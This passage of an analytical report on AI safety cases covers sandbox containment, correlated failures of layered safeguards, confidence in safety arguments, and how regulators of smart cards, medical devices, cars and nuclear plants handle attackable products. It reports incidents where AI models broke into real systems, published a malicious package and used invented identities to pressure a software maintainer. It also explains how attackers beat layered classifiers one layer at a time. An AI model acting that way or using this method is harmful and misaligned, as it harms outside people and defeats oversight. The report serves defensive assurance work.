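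The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour.

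Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed, and then widened its search. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the wider search found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had written that the models believed the real systems were part of a simulation, but it now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. A containment argument has the advantage that it does not depend on what a model believed. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

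These incidents are strong evidence that a developer's statement that a system is isolated is not enough, even when the developer has every reason to get it right. The two cases call for different evidence. Anthropic's connection was open, so an automatic attempt to reach an outside address before each run should have revealed it. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped. Such a test would probably have missed OpenAI's problem, because direct connections were blocked and the models had to find flaws in a service they were allowed to use. To find that kind of weakness, a developer has to list everything the sandbox can reach, check what each of those services can reach in turn, and have skilled testers try to get out.

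The OpenAI incident also complicates one of Moon and Varshney's main claims, that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, because the proof already covers every action in the list. But a more capable model is better at finding places where the running system differs from the mathematical description. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws. An unchanged sandbox that contained earlier models may therefore fail to contain a newer one, so the developer has to test it again with each new model.

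### What outer limits cannot reach

Containment does little to prevent harm from the answer itself. The weapons chatbot needs no tools to be dangerous. Its only action is to send text to a user, which is also its purpose. Blocking the harmful text would require interpreting it, so the developer must again rely on refusal training and classifiers. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for the same reason. Omar may pay the wrong account because of a false summary, even though the assistant sent it to the right person with the right permissions.

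A developer also cannot make a containment argument for released weights, because whoever downloads the model decides which tools to give it and which checks to run. But a company that uses an open-weight model in its own email assistant can still make one for that assistant, because the argument is about a particular deployment, whose limits work the same way whoever trained the model.

Harm that a model does within its granted permissions is harder to separate from normal use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 case in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access for a cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found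 no resulting real-world harm. The models did not escape the sandbox, which kept them away from AISI's other systems as intended, but their internet access was enough to let them approach strangers.

The permissions were arguably too broad. Replacing the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$ with a smaller subset $\mathcal{A}'$ cannot increase $H_{\max}$. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Access to a few approved download sites might have served that purpose without letting a model contact a software maintainer. The institute now plans finer network controls and will require a justification for any internet access. CaMeL goes further and sets the permitted steps separately for each request.

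Narrower permissions reduce the harm a compromised model can do, but they cannot remove the harm that the task itself makes possible. An assistant that pays suppliers has to be able to move money. If it can pay only approved suppliers, and no more than 500 dollars a day in total, an attacker who controls it for a week can misdirect at most 3,500 dollars. That may be acceptable for one office. But if 10,000 offices use the same assistant and one injected message works on all of them, the possible loss is 5 million dollars a day. A safety case therefore has to add up the maximum loss across every copy the same attack could reach, or include a limit on the whole service.

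## Combining safeguards that may fail together

Most developers use several safeguards at once, hoping that each will stop attackers who get past the others. How much each extra safeguard helps depends on which attacks the others miss.

Suppose two classifiers each stop 99% of attacks. If $A$ means that an attack passes the first classifier and $B$ that it passes the second, the share that passes both is

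$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Consider two classifiers that each block 99% of attacks. If they fail independently, the second misses 1% of the attacks that pass the first, and one attack in 10,000 gets through both. If the second misses a tenth of the attacks that pass the first, one in 1,000 gets through. If both classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, one in 100 gets through and the second classifier adds nothing. A tester who measured each classifier separately would report a 99% block rate in all three cases.

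The developer has to test the second layer on attacks that have beaten the first. Out of 10,000 attacks, about 100 would pass the first classifier. If the second stopped all 100, its true miss rate on such attacks could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, so up to 3 in 10,000 might get through both. Even a perfect result in a test of this size cannot establish the lower rate expected if the layers failed independently.

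### Why layers share weaknesses

Two layers can fail together just because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 98% of attacks are crude and never pass either classifier, while 2% use a disguise that has an even chance of fooling each one. Each classifier still stops 99% of attacks. But $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or one attack in 200, passes both. More generally, let $\theta$ be the chance that an attack of a particular kind passes each layer, and suppose that the layers fail independently for attacks of that kind. Averaged over all kinds, the share that passes both layers is

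$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if all attacks are equally hard to stop. An attacker who knows the disguise will use it every time and get through one time in four.

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several parts at once, such as a flood that ruins both a pump and its backup. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the parts, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two parts fails with probability $q$, both fail with probability of about

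$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, this is about one in 925, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third layer with the same shared weakness would lower it only to about one in 1,000. Keeping two layers and halving $\beta$ would lower it to about one in 1,700.

Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from records of how similar equipment has failed. Those records are less useful against attackers, who look for shared weaknesses. A value of $\beta$ measured on a fixed set of attacks will probably be too low once someone finds a technique that beats every layer.

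Safeguards for AI models have many possible common causes. A developer may train the model's refusals and its classifiers on the same collection of known jailbreaks, or build the classifiers from the model they protect. A disguise that is missing from the collection may then fool all of them. Safeguards that work in different ways can also share a weakness:

| Shared cause | Safeguards it can defeat together |
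|---|---|
| A disguise missing from the training data | Refusals, classifiers, and monitors that are language models |
| A cheap supply of stolen API keys | Bans, identity checks, and flags that build up on an account |
| A mistaken configuration change | Classifiers, logging and network limits |
| A small team busy with another incident | Human review, patching and emergency shutdown |

Layers also help less if an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose it takes 100 random tries on average to find a trick that beats one layer, and the tricks for two layers can be combined in one request. An attacker who learns only whether the whole request succeeded needs about $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ tries. If the service reveals which layer blocked the request, the attacker can beat one layer and then the other in about 200 tries. A service can reveal this through its refusals, because a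 refusal in the model's own words looks different from a classifier's standard error message. In tests of layered AI safeguards, extra layers made attacks harder, but attackers who worked on the layers one at a time could often still defeat them all.

A developer can make layers less likely to fail together by hiding which one responded, training them on different data, or adding a layer of another kind. The email assistant's list of permitted recipients complements a classifier well because the wording of an attack cannot change the list. One careless update could still disable both.

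The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, also combined two different kinds of protection: a software-based system and a simpler hardware backup (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). The original target was for the software to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hardware could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the less demanding target, and later tests supported it with high confidence. But nobody had specified how confident the regulators needed to be when they licensed the reactor.

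### The chance of harm and the chance of being wrong

A safety case involves two kinds of uncertainty: the probability that the system causes harm, and how far to trust the argument that produced this probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the second to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, one can be 95% confident in the next one.

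Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe this year, assuming that its safeguards fail independently. Nobody has checked this assumption. Let there be a 1% chance that it is false, in which case the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Adding layers until the calculation gives one in a billion would hardly change the total. The developer also cannot be more than 99% confident in its original claim, however small the calculated risk. To do better, it has to test the assumption.

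Bishop and colleagues worked out how much such doubt matters when the assessor knows nothing about what happens if the claim is false. Suppose the assessor has confidence $1-x$ that a system fails on no more than a share $y$ of demands. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails at exactly the rate $y$ if the claim is true, and every time if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

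$$y^* = (1-x)y + x = x + y - xy.$$

If a system could fail every time when a claim about it is wrong, someone who is 99% confident in a failure rate of one in 10,000 can rely only on a rate of about one in 100. To rely on a rate of one in 1,000, they would need 99.91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence of successful operation makes this bound much less severe, because a system that failed every time would have failed already. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. The method then updates every probability distribution that fits those beliefs on the test results, and uses the most pessimistic result.

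Bishop and colleagues give an example in which the assessor's initial claim is a failure rate of no more than 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most:

| Demands without a failure | Assessor initially 90% confident | Assessor initially 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

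Fifty successes bring the 99% confident assessor's bound close to the original claim, but no number of successes can take it below 0.0005, because the worst case assumes that the system is no better than the assessor said. The bound can fall further if the assessor also gives some initial probability to the system having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a short program with a proof of correctness, but it is hardly reasonable for a chatbot's refusals, given the record of jailbreaks.

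Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the chance that software will handle a whole series of future demands correctly, including when it has failed before. They stress that no single distribution of beliefs is the cautious choice for every question, because the one that gives the worst answer about the next thousand demands may not give the worst answer about the failure rate.

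Their calculation also assumes that failures on different demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from this assumption can have a large effect. An attacker who learns from each attempt makes failures far from independent. The method is therefore better suited to claims where nobody is choosing the inputs, such as the claim that an emergency shutdown works when staff trigger it, than to the claim that a classifier will stop the next jailbreak.

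### Adding up doubts

Doubts accumulate when a claim depends on several others. Barrett and colleagues examine one such claim from a published safety case template on cyber misuse, that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the model down within one more day. Counting the assumptions that connect these steps to their evidence and to the main claim, seven things have to be true.

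If the seven claims are independent and equally likely to be true, each needs a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the whole, because $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. Another method adds the doubt in each claim, and seven doubts of 0.7% also total about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the claims are only a small part of a complete safety case.

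They also point out that the three steps may not be independent, since the same team and budget may be responsible for all of them. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a valid lower limit on confidence without it. If claims that must all be true tend to be true together, confidence in the whole is higher than the product of the confidence in each. Dependence between layers of safeguards instead raises the risk above the product of their failure rates when the layers tend to fail together.

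A more thorough safety case can also receive a lower confidence figure, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Assessors may adjust the figure by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) calculate confidence as a probability only for arguments whose logic has already passed a separate check and, according to Barrett and colleagues, recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. A regulator should therefore be wary of a single confidence figure for a catastrophic risk, but can still use the calculation to find which doubts matter most.

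### Keeping a record of reasons to doubt

Checking the logic separately is part of a method called Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for actively searching for defeaters, which are recorded reasons why the argument might be wrong. Reviewers can develop a defeater into a counterclaim, or into a countercase with its own argument and evidence.

In the safety case for the weapons chatbot, a reviewer might record this defeater: "The developer trained both classifiers on the same jailbreaks, so they may miss the same new one." Until someone resolves it, the claim that only one attack in 10,000 gets through is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The developer can refute the defeater by testing the second classifier on new attacks that beat the first. If the tests confirm the defeater, the developer has to change the safeguards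 or the argument. The developer may also accept a remaining doubt, but only after assessing the risk openly.

Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to prove correct and easy to investigate. They want the people who wrote a safety case to challenge it first, then colleagues who did not write it, and finally outsiders. They compare this to a court, where prosecution and defence each argue one side. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. A participant thought the reviewers had succeeded partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

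Some doubts are hard to resolve in this way. A developer that cannot predict new kinds of attack may promise to watch for them after launch. But a reviewer can doubt that the monitoring would detect an attack nobody has imagined, and the developer cannot easily estimate the risk from one. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, which would mean arguing that the damage stays tolerable even if the monitoring fails.

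### Safety cases that reopen

Any of these conclusions can become outdated after launch. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep up to date with evidence from the system in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrates the idea with an example from aviation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the aim as keeping operational risk in line with the approved level, even as practice drifts from the original plan.

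UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is no longer supported and the developer has to reopen that part of the case.

For the chatbot, one indicator could be the share of attacks that beat the second classifier after beating the first. Suppose that each week the developer tests 100 new attacks that have beaten the first classifier, and reopens the safety case if more than 10 also beat the second. If the true share is 5%, a false alarm will occur about once in 87 weeks. If it rises to 15%, the alarm has about a 90% chance of going off each week. A lower limit would catch smaller increases but raise more false alarms.

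Such a test only shows how the classifiers handle attacks the testers know about. Some indicators can even look better as safety gets worse. For example, fewer accounts may be flagged for misuse because attackers have learned to avoid the monitor. A developer can guard against this by giving the safety case an expiry date, after which it lapses unless new tests support it. For capabilities that improve as quickly as cyber skills, a year is probably too long.

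*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes adjusting confidence in each claim as operating data arrive, so that assessors can also see how contrary evidence affects it. The hardest part may be deciding in advance how to respond to such evidence. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the original work on dynamic safety cases did not explain how to define the monitors or how to respond to a violation. The case should specify who will restrict the model and how soon, because users remain exposed if crossing a limit only leads to a meeting.

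### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) objects that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model at the time of release. In other industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Aeroplane engineers, for example, make a plane safe through decisions throughout its development, not only through test flights.

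They would therefore include choices such as what to leave out of the training data. They also fault some published arguments. In one cyber template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. AI researchers often justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but this justification fails if the researchers leave out the practices behind that record. The three critics warn that the result could be "paper safety", in which a document confirms what its authors had already decided.

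Supporters had already defended safety cases on other grounds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that writing out the full argument helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment, and that developers benefit from being able to choose methods that suit each system because the field changes quickly. Developers can get these benefits without copying every practice of older industries, and even a case written at release can expose a bad assumption.

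But the criticism about timing is strong where safeguards may fail together. Once a developer has trained two classifiers on the same data, no argument at release can make them independent. The developer would have to retrain one of them or add a different kind of safeguard, which is easier to plan at the start. Feakins, Habli and Morgan do not want to abandon safety cases for AI either. Their example covers development, deployment and the period afterwards.

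### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

An older objection, which applies to safety cases in every industry, is that people who set out to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known critic is Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among Leveson's main concerns, along with cases that engineers write only after finishing a system and cases that are mere paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

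The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the original manufacturers spent four years on the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He called military safety cases of the time "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

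Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. His review recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house with operators' help, and rename them "risk cases". It also concluded that a skilful and careful safety case would have saved the Nimrod aircraft.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms, responded to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He writes that her claim of much higher accident rates in offshore oil after the adoption of safety cases has no source and does not fit the published data. He accepts her point about confirmation bias, but says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously. He also cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards, though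 its findings on safety culture were mixed.

Hawkins would have the people writing a safety case challenge it as they write. After each new step in the argument, they must look for ways it could be wrong and address them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and engineers update it as the system changes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

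Accident statistics cannot settle the question for either side, because major accidents are rare and, as Wilkinson acknowledges, the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from that of other changes at the same time. The defence against confirmation bias therefore depends mainly on the people who challenge a case. They need access to the system and to unfavourable test results, enough expertise to build a countercase, and the authority to delay a release. If the developer chooses them and can ignore their findings, listing defeaters may also become a formality.

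## How other regulated industries judge products that can be attacked

Regulators of smart cards, medical devices, cars and nuclear plants regularly approve products and sites that nobody can prove secure. Each of them has had to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, who should play that attacker, and what to do when somebody finds a new attack. Their answers differ a good deal:

| | What the regulator fixes in advance | Who does the testing | When a new attack appears |
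|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cards (EU) | A points scale for attacks | An approved laboratory | Laboratories have to consider it in later evaluations |
| Medical devices (US) | Security objectives and the evidence to submit, but no pass mark | The manufacturer or testers it hires | The manufacturer assesses it and updates the device |
| Vehicles (UN) | A list of threats and countermeasures | The manufacturer, with sample tests by the approval authority | The manufacturer responds, and reports at least once a year |
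| Nuclear plants (US) | The strength of the attacker | A mock attack force | The regulator can revise the attacker it has specified |

### Points for an attack on a smart card

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires, with harder attacks scoring higher.

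In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method to chips such as those in bank cards. ENISA published this version as a draft that the European Commission had not yet adopted. An attacker can buy a card and work on it at home for as long as they like, so ENISA replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attack needs. It scores every attack twice, once for finding and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another card from written instructions.

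Suppose a laboratory recovers a secret key by disturbing a chip with a laser. The findings below are invented, but the points come from ENISA's tables:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Documents under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Public | 0 |
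| Cards needed | 10 to 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

The attack scores 26. ENISA's bands are Basic (16 to 20), Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 or more), and a score below 16 gets no rating. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card resists attackers of moderate ability but not those of high ability. A countermeasure that made each repetition take over a month would add 4 points, raising the score to 30, one point short of High.

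If the laser had revealed a master key that every card shares, an attacker would not need to repeat the attack. ENISA generally gives no points for repetition in that case, so the score would fall to 16.

The laboratory has to consider every type of attack in ENISA's catalogue, and agrees with the certification body on which ones to carry out. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. Evaluators rarely attack a product for longer than that, so they may have to estimate how long a complete attack would take. The developer can challenge the score, but the certification body makes the final decision.

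To save time, a laboratory may use special cards with some protections switched off. It then calculates the score in two ways. The first estimates the score for an attacker who has only ordinary cards. The second scores what the laboratory did and adds as many as 9 points for how closely the developer guards the special cards. In most cases the lower score counts. AI red teams get similar help when developers loosen a classifier for them, and they could report their results in the same two ways.

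### Medical devices and the missing probability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does not use a points scale, states in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to show, when they apply to sell a device, that they meet certain cybersecurity requirements.

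Manufacturers can use records of similar motors to estimate how often a pump's motor will fail, but FDA says nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past data or models. It therefore recommends assessing exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness in the device. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst about each weakness or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. FDA warns that if a penetration tester, who tries to break in on the manufacturer's behalf, can exploit a weakness today, real attackers will probably find it easier as the device ages.

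The uplift model for the weapons chatbot requires the number of attempts per year, the kind of figure FDA considers unobtainable. A safety case based on exploitability doesn't require that number, but it can no longer claim that expected harm is below a threshold $T$. It can only claim something like "no known weakness is both easy to exploit and seriously dangerous".

FDA leaves the testing to manufacturers, although it says that some may need outside testers to ensure enough independence. A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise, their independence from the designers, and the test's scope, length, methods and findings. A reviewer can then tell whether a clean result came from two days of work or two months. FDA also asks for the manufacturer's reasons for leaving any finding unfixed and, if an outside firm did the testing, the firm's original report.

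Two of FDA's other recommendations resemble a containment argument. One is that manufacturers should assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter or block messages on it. The other is that they should explain how the device would handle an attack that could harm many patients at once. FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient.

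### Cars that need watching after sale

Vehicle regulators approve the manufacturer as well as the car. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which covers how it finds risks, tests vehicles and responds to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type.

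An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, such as forged messages to the car or tampered software updates, along with countermeasures. The manufacturer also has to look for relevant threats not on the list. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has put its security measures in place. It tests only a sample of the measures, mainly ones that address high risks. It has to refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped a listed threat, tested too little or did not supply enough information.

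Vehicle manufacturers can rate attacks using ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard. Regulation 155 does not specify a rating method and mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a page from a vendor of vehicle security tools, recommends building the management system on the standard. Engineers who follow it rate the feasibility of each attack path, from very low to high, and combine this with the severity of the harm to decide which risks to treat. One of its suggested rating methods uses the five factors from Common Criteria. Manufacturers therefore use the difficulty of an attack to set priorities, whereas for smart cards it determines the level of resistance a product can claim.

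After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor vehicles on the road continually, including through their data and logs, and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it has to report new attacks and confirm that its countermeasures still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its vehicle approvals too.

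"Reasonable" is much vaguer than the one-month response in the weapons chatbot's safety case, and a safety case that used the word would leave $T_R$, the response time in the monitoring argument, undefined. Another problem is that the management system has to cover a vehicle type until the last one is off the road, but the manufacturer may not exist for that long. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German paper from May 2026 on what happens to safety duties after sale when a manufacturer ceases operations. AI developers can fail too, and although a hosted model usually disappears with its developer, published weights remain available.

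### A nuclear plant's specified attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies a design basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. When the NRC revised this threat in 2007, it assumed attackers who could split into several teams and enter from several points. An operator does not have to prepare for a stronger attack, but it cannot argue that the specified one is too unlikely to matter.

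EASI estimates whether guards would arrive in time. The operator then has to show that they can defend the plant in a live exercise. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes mock commando attacks, in which the plant's guards try to keep the attackers from destroying key equipment while a second set of guards protects the plant from real attacks. The NRC keeps the details secret.

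Before September 2001, operators often recruited the mock attackers from their own guards, other plants and the police, which made the tests inconsistent. The NRC later required a separate attack force, trained to NRC standards in tactics, fitness and firearms. It also increased inspections from about once every eight years to once every three. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, members of US special operations forces help design the attacks and independently judge how well the attackers perform.

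The NRC tests security at nuclear power plants with mock attacks to find weaknesses, which the operator then has to fix. An operator does not lose its licence simply because the attackers win. An older version of the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* states that the exercises "are not pass/fail inspections".

The NRC is now giving operators a larger role in the exercises. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners decided in April to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Operators will then run them while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant and, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), keep the right to review and approve the scenarios. Inspectors' time on the exercises will fall from 287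 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

Jeremy Groom, who heads the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants best and can make the attacks more realistic. That is plausible, but an operator that helps plan the attack also has a reason to steer it away from the plant's weak points. The inconsistent tests before 2001 are a reason to keep the attackers independent.

The NRC will also stop labelling exercise outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". Groom expects both sides to learn more when they are not trying to win. He may be right, since people who fear a bad grade have reason to hide problems. But an exercise without a stated result is weaker evidence that the plant can stop the specified attack. AI developers face the same choice when deciding whether a red team should help engineers find flaws or produce a result for a regulator.

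In June 2026 the NRC went further and proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance-based ones, in which it sets the goal and operators choose how to meet it. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry. NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money.

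Safety cases are open to the same dispute because they also let a developer choose its own methods. A performance-based rule is only as strong as its test of performance, and the NRC is loosening the rules while making operators responsible for the exercises that test performance.

### A jailbreak on the smart-card scale

The smart-card scale shows how much easier it is to copy a jailbreak than a physical attack. In ENISA's table, the jailbreak that took AISI's expert about 7 hours to find would score 1 point for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for an ordinary computer. Pasting in the finished prompt takes no skill and almost no time, so repeating the attack adds only 2 points, for the user's own computer, and brings the total to 9. Even if experts from several fields had needed more than a month to find the jailbreak, it would score only 15, which is still too low for a rating.

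This does not make AI safeguards worthless, because ENISA designed the scale for chips, whose attackers may need microscopes and lasers. An AI version would need different bands, since the current scale puts a jailbreak that takes ten minutes in the same category as one that takes a month.

Even with new bands, adding the two scores together would hide how easy an attack is to repeat. An attack that scored 24 for discovery and 2 for repetition would total 26, the same as the laser attack. But anybody could repeat the first attack once it was public, while each use of the laser takes days and equipment costing 10,000 to 200,000 euros. ENISA partly allows for this by giving more points for effort that every attacker has to repeat. For example, work that takes between an hour and a day earns 1 point for discovery and 3 for repetition. For a prompt that could reach millions of people, a regulator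 would do better to set a separate minimum score for repetition.

ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack shares everything with other attackers. It admits that this is the worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. Some people who find jailbreaks may also keep them private, but a developer cannot count on that.

How fast the defender reacts can also change the rating. If a card's issuer deactivates it within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week has no practical use. An attack on a key shared by the whole system may be worth a year's work, because the issuer cannot stop it by blocking one card. Banning an AI user is like blocking one card, and patching a jailbreak is like replacing the shared key, so an AI system's rating would have to depend on how quickly the developer patches.

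### Approving a product that changes every week

The developer in the weapons example retrains its classifiers every day, so it would change them about 90 times during a three-month evaluation. The smart-card scheme partly addresses this problem with composite evaluation, in which a laboratory tests new software on an already certified chip without evaluating the chip again. An AI laboratory could likewise test a new classifier around a model it had already examined. But even a composite evaluation takes one to three person-months, and the model may change too.

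The medical and vehicle schemes have had to adapt to software updates. FDA now lists secure and timely patching among its five security objectives, alongside older concerns such as confidentiality. It asks manufacturers to describe an update's path from the company's server to the device, because an attacker might interfere anywhere along it. It also separates changes that may affect cybersecurity from those that probably will not. Regulation 155 also treats updates as a threat, since an attacker could send a false update or block a real one. A companion regulation, No. 156, covers how manufacturers manage updates.

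Regulation 155 is probably the best suited of the four schemes to a product that changes weekly, because the management certificate covers the process that produces the changes. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then accept the change under the existing approval or order more tests.

This relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes matter. That is easier for a car, where engineers can keep the entertainment system separate from the brakes, than for a language model, where retraining can affect any answer. A notification rule for AI would probably have to depend on changes in the results of repeated tests like SecureBio's, because a developer's description of an update may not reveal its effect.

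Nuclear plants change slowly, so an exercise every three years may be enough to keep up with changes to the plant, but attackers' tools may change faster. The NRC's April decision also cut routine cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, although AISI's results show that AI cyber capabilities can change greatly within a year.

### Making attack skill comparable

A points scale is useful only if two laboratories would give the same attack roughly the same score. ENISA therefore defines its levels of expertise by what a person can do. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt published ones to a new target. A proficient attacker can follow detailed instructions and adjust the settings, while a layman has no particular skill. These definitions would suit jailbreaks fairly well, since inventing a technique clearly takes more skill than pasting one in.

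The laboratories also need a common standard. Slides from the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012) describe how the schemes qualify a laboratory for a type of product, keep its skills close to the state of the art, and share catalogues of attacks so that evaluations are consistent.

AI red teams have nothing equivalent, even though they can put in as much effort. Three person-months is roughly 500 hours, and Anthropic's bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours. But a certification body knows what kind of people worked those 500 hours and which attacks they had to consider. If AI red teams shared a catalogue of attacks, FAR.AI would also have had to consider adaptive attacks, or justify leaving them out to someone who could object.

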